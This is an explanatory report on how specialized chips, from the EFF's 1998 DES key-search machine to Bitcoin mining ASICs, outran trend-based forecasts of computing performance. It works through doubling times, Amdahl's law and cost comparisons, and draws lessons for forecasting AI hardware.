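# How Specialized Chips Have Upset Performance Forecasts, and What That Means for Forecasting AI

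## How computer performance is forecast and what a specialized chip changes

Most forecasts of computing power are extrapolations. A forecaster measures how fast computers have been improving, assumes the pace will hold, and calculates when some task, such as breaking a code or training a neural network of a given size, will become affordable. This method worked well for decades because general-purpose processors (CPUs, the chips that run any program reasonably well) improved at a fairly steady rate. But a chip designed for one task may do it tens to thousands of times more efficiently than the machines on which the forecast was based, so a single product can deliver a gain that was forecast to take a decade.

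Bitcoin mining is one example. Miners compute one function, a cryptographic hash, repeatedly until an output falls below a target. In 2013 a company called ASICMiner sold a small USB device that did only this. Its chip was made with a 130-nanometre process, while the AMD Radeon 7970, a graphics card popular with miners, used a 28-nanometre one. Smaller numbers mean smaller transistors, so at face value AMD could fit about twenty times as many into the same area. Yet the ASICMiner chip used about a fortieth of the card's energy per hash, according to Taylor's (2017) history of mining hardware. A projection of mining efficiency based only on graphics cards would have been too low by more than five doublings.

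### Fitting the line

Trend forecasters pick a measure, such as transistors per chip, calculations per second or calculations per dollar, and fit a growth rate to its past values. Because the growth is roughly exponential, they usually quote a doubling time. If the measure grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time in years is D = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), and the forecast for t years ahead is today's value × 2^(t/D).

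Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, estimates that microprocessor performance improved by a factor of 1.4 a year for more than forty years. That rate doubles performance about every two years and compounds to a factor of roughly a million over the whole period.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the performance measure and the years fitted. Hennessy's figure counts total throughput, including the move from one processor core per chip to 32. Hennessy and Patterson (2018), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, give 60% a year for the best period, which began in the 1980s, and only 3% for a single core in the year before they wrote. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 18 months and about 23 years. Growth in performance per dollar slowed as well. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General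 Purpose Technology*, report 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and less than 10% since 2008. A forecaster who expected 48% a year for ten years and got 8% would overshoot by a factor of more than twenty, because performance per dollar would have roughly doubled instead of growing fiftyfold.

So the line can bend downwards too, and the reason it did so goes a long way towards explaining why special chips became attractive.

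### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the interval to two years. People often restate the law as a doubling of performance, but extra transistors make a computer faster only if the chip can power them without overheating. For about thirty years this was possible because a transistor's power use fell roughly in proportion to its area.

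In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out the effects of shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues summarize the result in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. The gates get faster and cheaper and use less energy, and power per unit of area stays constant. A transistor's power is its switching frequency times its capacitance times the square of its voltage. If designers reduce every dimension and the voltage by a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls by the same factor, so the energy per switch falls by 1.4³, or about 2.7. The smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast, so it uses half as much power as the old one. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so a chip of the same size can do nearly three times the work without running hotter.

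This stopped around 2004, according to Jouppi's *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025). Transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current when they are off, so designers could no longer lower the voltage much without wasting more power on leakage. If the voltage stays the same, a 1.4-fold shrink cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many transistors then draw about 1.4 times the power from the same area, even at an unchanged frequency, and the rise repeats with each generation.

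To limit power use, manufacturers held clock speeds down and left part of the chip idle. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated the resulting loss of performance from data on some 2,600 CPUs and graphics processors. In their model, a very large chip (800 square millimetres) with 5-nanometre transistors could in principle deliver about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre chip, but under an 800-watt limit it delivers about 300 times. In *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, Horowitz (2014) concluded that power had replaced transistor count as the main limit on performance, and that further progress would need specialized hardware.

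When power is the limit, operations per second equal watts divided by joules per operation, so reducing the energy per operation increases speed.

### Where a narrow chip saves energy

A CPU does very little arithmetic for the energy it uses. To add two numbers, it must fetch an instruction from memory, interpret it, find the operands and decide what order to run nearby instructions in, often guessing which way the program will branch. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) gives figures for 28-nanometre chips. Adding two 32-bit integers takes 63 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules each), but running that addition as an instruction on an ARM A-15 processor takes over 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much. A chip with the sequence of operations wired into it avoids nearly all of this overhead. At 100 watts, the higher figure allows 400 billion additions a second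 and the lower one about 1.6 quadrillion. No real chip reaches the second rate, because the calculation leaves out the energy needed to move data to the adders.

Using narrower numbers saves more energy and space. Programs on a CPU tend to use 32- or 64-bit numbers because the hardware provides them, though many tasks need far fewer digits. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) reports that, at 45 nanometres, a 16-bit integer multiplication uses 0.62 picojoules and a 64-bit floating-point one uses 20, about 32 times as much. Dally and colleagues estimate that, at 14 nanometres, an 8-bit adder occupies 4 square micrometres and a 64-bit floating-point multiplier 3,600.

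Most of a specialized chip's speed comes from running many copies of a circuit at once, which is possible because each copy is small and uses little energy. Dally and colleagues built a chip called Darwin for comparing DNA sequences. One of its processing elements does in a single clock cycle what took a CPU 37 cycles. The chip has 4,096 of these elements, busy nearly all the time, which multiplies the speedup by another 4,034, for a total of about 150,000. A well-tuned CPU program would narrow the gap, because the one in the comparison did not use the processor's instructions for handling several numbers at once.

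Moving data takes more energy than computing with it. According to *Dark Memory*, fetching one 16-bit number from DRAM, the computer's main memory, takes 640 picojoules, as much as 3,556 additions. Better transistors have done little to reduce the energy of memory access. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, compare published measurements at 45 and 7 nanometres. The energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while that of a 64-bit access to standard memory stayed at about 1,300, so the ratio rose from roughly 350 to nearly 1,000. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives 5 picojoules per bit of DRAM access and 0.15 for a 16-bit operation, which implies a ratio of about 500 for a 16-bit number.

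Designers of specialized chips therefore put small memories beside the arithmetic units and have the chip reuse each number many times before fetching another. Jouppi gives a reuse factor of more than 100 for Google's first AI chip. A CPU designer cannot plan data movement this closely, because different programs use data in different orders.

Specialized chips help only with suitable tasks. The later journal version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* describes these as tasks where many calculations can run at once, the pattern of work is stable and regular, each fetch from memory supports a lot of computation, and low precision is enough. Bitcoin hashing is close to ideal because every trial is independent and needs almost no memory.

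### Four kinds of chip

Graphics processors (GPUs) and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) fall between the CPU and the fully fixed design, the application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, at perhaps a third of a CPU's clock speed. An engineer can rewire an FPGA's circuits after manufacture. An ASIC's circuits are fixed at the factory for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Dally and colleagues compared the performance per watt of all four on an image-recognition network and a DNA-alignment algorithm that fills in a large table of scores cell by cell.

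| Chip | Image recognition (images per second per watt) | DNA alignment (million cells per second per watt) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| GPU | 70.6 | 256 |
| FPGA | 10.8 | 977 |
| ASIC | 150 | 16,279 |

How much a specialized chip improves performance depends on which chip it is compared with. For DNA alignment, the ASIC beats the CPU by a factor of about 1,500 and the GPU by a factor of 64. For image recognition, it beats the CPU by a factor of 15 and the GPU by only 2, and Dally and colleagues attribute even that gap to the type of memory on the two boards. The GPU does well at image recognition because its makers had already built in circuits for neural-network arithmetic. When one such GPU, Nvidia's V100, runs its 16-bit matrix instruction, they estimate that 77% of the energy goes into arithmetic, so a dedicated chip could save at most 23% of the energy on that step. Dally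 works for Nvidia, which has an interest in this conclusion, and the estimate leaves out any energy a dedicated chip might save on moving data.

### Turning a jump into years

A forecaster wants to know how far a jump moves the date. Suppose a measure doubles every D years and a new chip multiplies it by J at a stroke. The old trend would have needed a time T such that 2^(T/D) = J, which gives

years of trend = D × log₂(J).

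A 40-fold gain is 5.3 doublings, or 16 years of ordinary progress at one doubling every three years. *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly equates an AI chip 1,000 times as efficient as a CPU with 26 years of CPU improvement, which implies a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

The result depends as much on the trend as on the chip. The same 40-fold gain equals 9 years of progress for CPUs that improve by 48% a year and 48 years for CPUs that improve by 8%. A large number of years may only mean that the old technology had nearly stopped improving.

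The jump also happens only once, and afterward the specialized chip improves mostly through better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff separate the two effects with a ratio they call the chip specialization return, which is the total gain divided by the gain that better transistors alone would bring. In one video game they examined, frame rates rose about fivefold across GPUs released between 2011 and 2017, but the specialization return rose only 1.27-fold. A forecaster who has missed a jump can often resume extrapolating from a higher starting point.

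### When only part of the job gets faster

A chip rarely speeds up everything a program does. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect. If the chip accelerates a share f of the original running time by a factor s, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If a program spends 90% of its time on a step that a new chip does 1,000 times faster, the whole program runs 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, times faster. Even if the chip did that step instantly, the program would run only 10 times faster. If performance doubles every three years, a 9.9-fold speedup equals about 10 years of progress, but a forecaster who used the 1,000-fold figure would count it as 30.

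Darwin ran into a ceiling of this sort. Its designers calculated that making the alignment step 150,000 times faster would make the standard software only 4 to 5 times faster overall, because an earlier filtering step has to wait for main memory. They achieved an overall speedup of more than 200 times by changing the algorithm to do far less filtering and far more alignment. This was possible because the law's limit applies only if the program stays the same.

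### Speed, watts and dollars

Forecasters also have to choose which J to use. The USB miner ran at 330 million hashes a second, about half the graphics card's 675 million. It was 40 times better per watt and, by Taylor's figures, 4.4 times better per dollar of purchase price. If each measure doubles every three years, the miner was 3 years behind the card in raw speed, 16 years ahead per watt and 6 years ahead per dollar.

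When work splits easily across chips, the speed of one chip hardly matters, because the owner can buy more of them. The relevant figure is total cost of ownership, which is the purchase price plus the cost of power and upkeep over the hardware's life. FPGA miners cost more than GPUs for the same hashing rate but were up to five times as energy-efficient, and Taylor estimates they broke even after a year or two. Performance per watt matters most to someone who runs machines around the clock or has a fixed supply of electricity.

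None of these ratios includes the design cost, the one-off expense of designing the chip and making its masks, the stencils that pattern each layer of silicon. The journal version of *The Decline of Computers* puts it at about $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018 and about $30 million on older technology. An $80 million design cost adds $8,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000, and $80 in a run of a million. Small ventures can enter the market by using older manufacturing processes. ASICMiner raised about $160,000 in its share offering, and its 130-nanometre chip was still much more energy-efficient than the newest graphics cards.

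A buyer of a specialized chip also needs to know how long it will stay ahead of CPUs, and we can calculate this with the years-of-trend formula. At the 48% annual improvement of the early 2000s, CPUs would have caught up with a chip ten times better in about six years, but at 8% they need thirty years.

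## Code-breaking: the machine that searched the DES key space

Forecasters spent more than twenty years estimating how long it would take to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. Some based their estimates on ordinary computers, while others worked out the price of a machine built only to search for keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built such a machine, so we can check both kinds of estimate against a real result.

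### The size of the search

DES scrambles data in blocks of 64 bits, using a secret key of 56 bits. Everyone knows the procedure, so an attacker needs only the key. The crudest attack is brute force: decrypt a scrambled block with one key after another until the result makes sense. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. The right one can turn up anywhere in the search, so on average an attacker tries half of them, and

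average time = 2⁵⁵ / keys tested per second.

A PC with a 200 MHz Pentium processor, a good machine in 1997, tested about a million keys a second. At that speed, the average search for a DES key takes 1,140 years, and each extra bit in the key would double that time. But the trials are independent, so 1,140 such PCs would need only one year on average.

### Counting ordinary computers

In January 1997 the security company RSA offered $10,000 to whoever first decrypted a message it had encrypted with DES. Rocke Verser, a contract programmer in Colorado, started a project called DESCHALL, in which volunteers' computers tested keys in their idle time. In *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*, Curtin and Dolske (1998), two of its organizers, describe how one slow server handed out ranges of keys over the internet. Each computer asked for another range when it finished.

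DESCHALL found the key on June 17, after searching just under 25% of the possible keys. About 78,000 internet addresses took part in total, but only about 14,000 did on the busiest day, and the peak speed was 7 billion keys a second. These figures come from a data sheet issued with the project's press release. Gering (1997), who posted the *DESCHALL Press Release* to a cryptography mailing list, complained that the organizers had stressed the size of the effort so much that news reports took it as evidence that DES was safe.

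US officials soon used the figures in the same way. On June 26, William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a House committee that 78,000 computers had needed 96 days to break one message. In March 1998, Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that the job had taken "14,000 Pentium-level computers over four months" (*Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, 1998). He said the FBI obviously did not have such resources.

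Both men overstated the effort. Litt treated the busiest day as typical. At that day's rate, DESCHALL would have searched the entire key space in four months, but it searched only a quarter of it. Crowell also said that the same effort would take 7,000 years against a 64-bit key. The eight extra bits multiply the work by 256, so 96 days becomes about 67 years.

Their choice of hardware mattered far more. EFF's *Overview* of its project pointed out that every official estimate assumed general-purpose computers, which are badly suited to DES, and concluded that the officials were either lying or incompetent. But EFF was campaigning against the government's encryption policy at the time. The published transcript of Crowell's testimony also has a passage blacked out just after he says that law enforcement has no brute-force solution, so outsiders cannot tell what he told the committee about special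 hardware.

### Pricing the chip

Cryptographers were considering special hardware for breaking DES before it became a standard. Whitfield Diffie saw the draft in March 1975 and guessed that a machine that could find a key in a week would cost $650 million. He and Martin Hellman soon lowered the estimate to $20 million and the time to a day, as Diffie (1998) recalls in his *Foreword* to EFF's book about its machine. They imagined a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, which would find a key in 10 hours on average. They put the cost at about $5,000 per key and expected it to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

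Diffie presented the idea in August 1976 at a workshop of the National Bureau of Standards, the agency responsible for DES. Engineers there doubted that a $10 chip could work so fast, and one thought a million chips would cost closer to $100 apiece. The workshop estimated that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not run before 1990 (Meissner, 1976, *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*). One subgroup priced a million-chip version at $72 million and gave it a 10–20% chance of success.

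*Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1993) gave the first really detailed design. Michael Wiener, of the Canadian telecommunications laboratory Bell-Northern Research, specified a chip down to its individual logic gates and used an established manufacturing process so that he would not have to guess at future technology. Much of DES consists of rearranging bits, which takes many instructions on a processor but only wires on a specialized chip, so those steps occupy no gate area in Wiener's design. The cipher puts each block through 16 rounds of scrambling. Wiener gave each round its own circuit, like stations on an assembly line, so that the chip worked on 16 keys at once and finished one every clock cycle.

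His chip would test 50 million keys a second, the same rate as 2,500 workstations of the day, and cost $10.50 to make. A $1 million machine would hold 57,600 of these chips and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Design would cost about $500,000 more and take three people ten months.

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie, Wiener and four colleagues, January 1996) compared what attackers with different budgets could do with off-the-shelf FPGAs and with custom chips (ASICs). The average times to find a DES key were as follows.

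| Budget | FPGAs | Custom chips |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 38 years | – |
| $10,000 | 556 days | – |
| $300,000 | 19 days | 3 hours |
| $10 million | 13 hours | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | – | 12 seconds |

They used these figures to recommend key lengths that would resist the strongest attacker. Each added bit doubles the search time, so the $300 million machine would need about 70 days to break each message encrypted with a 75-bit key. They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. For data that had to stay secret for 20 years, they assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months. That makes about 13 doublings, which they rounded up to 14 extra bits, and they recommended 90-bit keys.

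The group was wrong about ordinary computers, however. It called a 56-bit search "infeasible" for a hobbyist with scavenged computer time, but 17 months later DESCHALL completed one using scavenged time on thousands of people's computers.

### The EFF machine

EFF began looking into the problem in 1997. It first planned to use a large FPGA machine of the kind chip designers use for testing, but it never got access to one. Paul Kocher of Cryptography Research had worked with engineers who could make custom chips cheaply in batches of a few thousand, and EFF switched to that approach.

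Each chip held 24 identical circuits called search units. A unit ran at 40 MHz, about an eighth of the clock speed of a fast processor at the time, and took 16 clock cycles to try a key. It therefore tested 2.5 million keys a second, and the whole chip tested 60 million. The plan called for 1,536 chips on 24 circuit boards, housed in casings recycled from old Sun workstations. Together they would test 92 billion keys a second and find a key in 4.5 days on average. The finished machine was slightly larger, with over 37,000 active search units according to the website of the chip company Rambus, compared with the 36,864 planned.

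An ordinary PC controlled the chips and checked their results. By Amdahl's law, a slow PC could have slowed the whole machine, so the designers left it very little to check. When a unit decrypted a block, it checked whether all eight bytes were plausible characters, such as letters, digits or punctuation. About one wrong key in 65,000 passed by chance. The unit then tried each of those keys on a second block, and about one in 65,000 of them passed again. That left the PC at most about 17 million of the 72 quadrillion keys to examine, which a Pentium could do in less than a minute.

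EFF budgeted $80,000 for labour and $130,000 for materials, and says the final cost stayed under $250,000. Fewer than ten people worked on the project, all part-time, and volunteers wrote the software. In July 1998 the machine found the key to a new RSA challenge after 56 hours at 88 billion keys a second, according to the EFF press release. That was about half the average time, because the machine found the key after searching a quarter of the possible keys. Volunteers on the internet had taken 39 days to solve the previous challenge.

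The volunteers got faster too. In January 1999 the machine and the volunteer network distributed.net together solved another challenge in under 23 hours. EFF (1999) put their combined speed at more than 240 billion keys a second. If the machine was still running at about 90 billion, the volunteers were supplying around 150 billion, up from a peak of 34 billion the winter before.

### How the estimates compare

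A search takes half as long with twice the hardware, so each estimate can be rescaled to the $130,000 that EFF budgeted for materials. The $2,000 price in the PC row comes from a remark by Blaze and colleagues that a $200 chip cost about a tenth as much as a PC.

| Estimate | Hardware | Original figures | Average time for $130,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs at 1997 speed | 200 MHz Pentium | $2,000 each | 18 years |
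| Workshop subgroup, 1976 | Custom chips, by 1990 | $72 million, 10 hours | 231 days |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Custom chips | $20 million, 10 hours | 64 days |
| Wiener, 1993 | Custom chips | $1 million, 3.5 hours | 27 hours |
| Blaze and colleagues, 1996 | FPGAs | $300,000, 19 days | 44 days |
| Blaze and colleagues, 1996 | Custom chips | $300,000, 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Wiener, 1997 | Custom chips | $1 million, 35 minutes | 4.5 hours |
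| EFF machine, 1998 | Custom chips | $130,000, 4.5 days | 4.5 days |

The 1997 figures come from Wiener (1997), *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*. Wiener assumed that newer manufacturing made his chip six times faster for the same money, and calculated that 21 of the new chips would match all the computers in DESCHALL.

Per dollar, the EFF machine searched keys about 1,400 times as fast as PCs. Including the cost of design labour lowers that to about 900, equivalent to nearly 15 years of progress at one doubling every 18 months. The comparison overstates the chip's advantage a little. EFF's chip was 60 times as fast as a Pentium but only 11 times as fast as the fastest processor in the DESCHALL tests, a 500 MHz Alpha that checked 5.3 million keys a second. Software also changes the baseline. The 1996 group said an FPGA was 1,000 times faster than a PC, which implies that the PC checked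 30,000 keys a second, but by 1997 DESCHALL's carefully tuned program checked a million a second on a Pentium.

EFF's machine was between 4 and 24 times slower than the three custom-chip estimates made from 1993 onwards, which assumed larger orders and more elaborate designs. Wiener's machine would have cost about $17 per chip, including boards and casings, while EFF's cost about $85. EFF acknowledged that it could have had cheaper or faster chips if it had spent more on design. The estimates therefore held up as descriptions of what a well-funded attacker could do, and they erred on the side of overstating the threat. But the 1996 group was wrong to think that custom chips were only for serious, well-funded operations, since a nonprofit built this machine with $80,000 of labour.

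The older forecasts were less accurate. Custom chips reached Diffie and Hellman's forecast of $50 per key about a decade late, judging by the 1996 group's estimate of $38. The workshop's engineers were far too pessimistic about cost. They expected a search of the whole key space to take 20 hours on a $72 million machine, but Wiener's 1993 machine would have done it in 7 hours for $1 million plus design costs. Forecasters who assumed a purpose-built machine could still get the price wrong, and designing the chip helped a great deal.

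### Why the cryptographers expected the chip

Cryptographers who advise on key length must plan for the best machine anyone might build, because underrating an attacker exposes secrets. Overrating one only makes keys a few bits longer than necessary, which adds almost no computation. A forecaster who wants to know when most people will be able to afford some computation doesn't have this reason to consider unusual hardware.

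DES also hardly changed in 20 years. It was a published federal standard, built into products all over the world. One objection at the 1976 workshop was that users could quickly change their encryption procedure and leave the owner of an expensive machine with nothing to attack, but a chip designed in 1993 would still have been useful in 1998. Anyone who applies the method to AI has to guess which calculations will still matter when the chip is ready.

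Chips searching for keys do not need to communicate, so multiplying the speed of one chip by the number of chips gives a reliable estimate of the machine's speed, with very little loss. The same is true of Bitcoin mining. Breakdowns are also easy to allow for, because a failed chip matters only if it was searching the range that contains the key. Wiener expected about one failure for every 270 keys found.

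An attacker also knows what a successful search is worth. The search yields one key, so a forecaster can compare the cost of finding it with the value of the messages it protects, without predicting how many customers a chip will attract. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, a later guide, used DES as its baseline. It assumed that DES had been hard enough to break to give businesses adequate protection until 1982, and extrapolated from there.

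Forecasts that assume the best chip can still be too optimistic when they go far beyond any actual design. According to Diffie, Robert Jueneman of Satellite Business Systems predicted in 1981 that by 1995 a $10 million machine would find a DES key in two seconds. The 1996 group, working from the price and speed of actual chips, estimated that a machine at that price would take six minutes, 180 times as long.

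## Bitcoin mining: from graphics cards to mining chips

Bitcoin mining is a brute-force search, like the search for a DES key, but it continues indefinitely and earns money for the miners. About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collects newly issued coins plus transaction fees. The number of new coins was 50 per block at the launch in January 2009 and halves roughly every four years. By early 2013, miners had moved from ordinary PCs to chips that could only mine. Along the way, hobbyists posted the speed, price and power draw of their machines on public forums.

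### Why hashing suits a fixed circuit

A miner starts with the header of a proposed block, a short string that includes a number called the nonce, which the miner can set freely. The miner runs the header through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into an apparently random 256-bit number, and then runs the result through SHA-256 again. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid. Otherwise the miner changes the nonce and tries again, because nobody knows how to work backwards from the output. The target depends on a setting called the difficulty, d:

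expected hashes per block = d × 2³².

At the initial difficulty of 1, a block took about 4.3 billion double hashes. Spread over ten minutes, that is 7 million a second, which Taylor equates with four to eight processor cores. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software resets the difficulty to match the network's speed. If the network's speed doubles, the difficulty doubles too, and blocks arrive at the old pace. A faster machine therefore gives its owner a larger share of a fixed payout and leaves less for miners who keep their old machines.

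SHA-256 has 64 rounds, each made of 32-bit additions, rotations and simple logic. The rotations need only wires, like the bit rearrangements in DES. Each round needs the result of the one before, so a chip cannot compute the rounds of a single hash in parallel. But a designer can give every round its own circuit, as Wiener did for DES, so that the chip works on a different hash in each circuit and finishes a double hash every clock cycle.

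### From processors to programmable chips

An overclocked six-core Intel processor, the Core i7-990x, eventually reached 33 million hashes a second. Mining software for graphics cards appeared in September 2010, and the best cards were much faster than processors. AMD's $450 Radeon 7970 reached 675 million hashes a second, about 20 times the Intel chip's rate, while Nvidia's GTX 570 reached only 155 million. Enthusiasts hung five cards at a time in the open air over a cheap motherboard, and the more ambitious ones moved into warehouses because homes could not supply the power.

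Miners compare efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy needed for a trillion hashes. At 200 watts, the 7970 used 296,000 J/TH. Boards with four FPGAs, which miners began using in June 2011, reached 860 million hashes a second. Taylor gives their power as 39 watts in one place and 60 in another, so they used between about 45,000 and 70,000 J/TH. The boards were slow to replace graphics cards because they cost more for the same speed. A four-chip board cost $1,060, or about $1,230 per billion hashes a second, compared with $670 per billion for the 7970.

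### The first mining chips

Three small ventures then raced to build an ASIC. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, began taking orders for ASIC miners in June 2012. Three Chinese nationals founded ASICMiner the next month, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier and so controlling the ledger. A founder of the third venture, Avalon, had designed a popular FPGA board. All three ventures adapted FPGA designs and cared more about finishing early than about the quality of their chips.

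ASICMiner posted photographs of its chip on 28 December 2012, and by 14 February its machines were computing 2 trillion hashes a second. Avalon was the first to deliver to a customer, the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik, who received his machine on 30 January 2013. Its 300 chips did 66 billion hashes a second on 600 watts. It earned about 15 bitcoins on its first day, and machines in that batch had sold for 108, so at that rate it would have paid for itself in about a week. The website ZeptoBars opened up one of the chips, and its *Avalon* (2013) describes a square of silicon 4 millimetres across that was as fast as an AMD 6970 graphics card and drew about 2.5 watts.

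Avalon's first batch was 300 machines, and *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimated that about that many would outpace all the other miners in the world combined.

ASICMiner's chip needed 7,600 J/TH, making it roughly 40 times as efficient as the 7970. That gain equals 16 years of progress if efficiency doubles every three years, or 10.5 years if it doubles every two. These figures measure a hypothetical forecaster's error, since nobody seems to have published a forecast of mining efficiency extrapolated from graphics cards. A forecaster who had been watching FPGAs would have been less surprised, because the chip was 6 to 9 times as efficient as FPGAs, which is 8 to 10 years of progress at one doubling every three years.

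The gain was so large that buying USB sticks and running them for a year cost less than the electricity for graphics cards a miner already owned. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running 7970s for a year cost about $260 in electricity for each billion hashes a second. Taylor's price ratio implies that USB sticks with the same speed cost about $150, plus $7 for a year's power.

Mining chips also came with plenty of warning. Butterfly Labs advertised its machines seven months before any mining chip reached a customer, and ASICMiner explained its plans and answered hundreds of questions on a public forum. Mining revenue was an even earlier sign. In July 2010 a bitcoin was worth 8 cents, so the world's miners together earned about $210,000 a year in new coins, less than half of the $500,000 that Butterfly Labs' masks cost. By February 2013 Avalon was selling machines for 75 bitcoins, or $1,600, which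 implies a price of $21 a coin and a payout of about $28 million a year, enough to make a chip worth designing even if it captured only a tenth of it.

### What Butterfly Labs promised

Chip sellers also made forecasts, and theirs were too optimistic. Butterfly Labs offered machines at $20 to $33 for each billion hashes a second, and took more than $250,000 in orders on the first day. It planned to ship in November 2012. A later post by the blogger mrb, *Company Announces 65nm Chip for Mining Bitcoins, Funded with Venture Capital*, gave the date as December. The chip only appeared on 8 February 2013, according to the Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs*, and the company needed nearly a year to clear its backlog.

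Heat caused much of the delay. The chip drew four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every machine. The smallest model, the Jalapeño, was supposed to contain one chip but shipped with two, drawing about 30 watts for 4.5 billion hashes a second. That made it about 44 times as efficient as the 7970. If the chip had met its power target, the Jalapeño would have been between 180 and 360 times as efficient.

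Late delivery hurt buyers of mining machines more than buyers of most products, because mining difficulty kept rising. Taylor calculates that at the average rate difficulty grew up to 2017, a machine earned 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and another 25% in the next three. A customer whose machine arrived six months after everybody else's therefore lost about four-fifths of its earnings.

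As a forecast for the whole industry, the company's announcement was nearly right about the date, because Avalon delivered within three months of the promised month. It was wrong about the supplier, and the announced efficiency was several times too high.

### The race to 16 nanometres

The first chips were crude, and rivals quickly improved on them. More than 37 efforts to build a mining ASIC followed. BitFury's 55-nanometre chip, released in mid-2013, used 800 J/TH thanks to a circuit laid out by hand. HashFast and CoinTerra released 28-nanometre machines months later that were less efficient, at more than 1,100 J/TH, and both companies went out of business.

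The table gives the efficiency of some well-known devices. The last row comes from MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*, a list of machines with their launch dates, and the other rows come from Taylor.

| Device | J/TH | Gain over the 7970 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon 7970, 28 nm | 296,000 | 1 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 45,000–70,000 | 4–7 |
| ASICMiner USB stick, 130 nm | 7,600 | 39 |
| BitFury, 55 nm | 800 | 370 |
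| Bitmain Antminer S9, 16 nm | 98 | 3,000 |
| BitFury, 16 nm | 70 | 4,200 |
| Bitmain Antminer S23 XP Hyd, 2026 | 9 | 33,000 |

Taylor says that BitFury's 16-nanometre miners were 8,000 times as efficient as graphics cards. His own figures for the 7970 give a ratio of about 4,200, or 6,300 if the card drew 300 watts, as he assumes elsewhere. He may have had a less efficient card in mind, but he does not name one. MiningBoard claims in its headline that miners have become 827,000 times as efficient since the USB stick, but it overstates the stick's energy use by a factor of 1,000. The true ratio is about 830.

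From the first chips to the S9, which MiningBoard dates to mid-2016, efficiency doubled about every six and a half months. Much of this gain came from adopting newer manufacturing processes that were already for sale, since ASICMiner had started with transistors several generations old. Efficiency then improved more slowly, by about elevenfold in the ten years from the S9 to the best machines of late 2026, or one doubling every three years.

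Resuming extrapolation as soon as the first chip appeared was therefore not safe. A forecaster who started again from the USB stick in early 2013, assuming one doubling every three years, would have expected about a twofold gain by mid-2016. The actual gain was 77-fold, so this forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 35, almost as much as the first forecast. The ordinary trend worked again only after miners had caught up with the newest manufacturing process.

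In the 2020s the industry's own roadmaps were too optimistic. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) reproduces a projection that new machines would reach 5.5 J/TH during 2025, but the best that MiningBoard lists for that year use 11, and the best of 2026 use 9. The machines in service are less efficient than the newest ones. The Cambridge group surveyed firms with nearly half of the network's computing power and found an average of 28.2 J/TH in June 2024, when the best new machines used 12.

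### What the network's hash rate measures

Since the difficulty is public, anyone can calculate how many hashes per second the whole network performs, and charts of this hash rate look like charts of technical progress. But

hash rate = total power ÷ energy per hash,

so it rises when chips improve and also when miners plug in more of them. How many they plug in depends mostly on the price of bitcoin. Each machine runs as long as it earns more than its electricity costs, so if the price doubles, machines that were losing money become worth switching on again.

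Based on the Princeton comparison, the network computed about 20 trillion hashes a second in early 2013. *On Mining* (Buterin, 2014) put the rate at 100 quadrillion in June 2014, about 5,000 times as high. The best chips by then used about 700 J/TH, at most 420 times less energy per hash than the 7970. So even if every miner had switched from the 7970 to the best chip, the network must have drawn at least 12 times as much power as in early 2013.

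Between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, the hash rate grew from 143 to 796 exahashes (quintillions of hashes) a second, a rise of 455%, while electricity use rose 111%, according to Cambridge's model. Efficiency, measured in hashes per unit of electricity, therefore improved 2.6-fold. The hash rate doubled every 1.6 years, but efficiency doubled only every 2.9 years, so using the hash rate to measure hardware progress would make chips appear to improve nearly twice as fast as they did.

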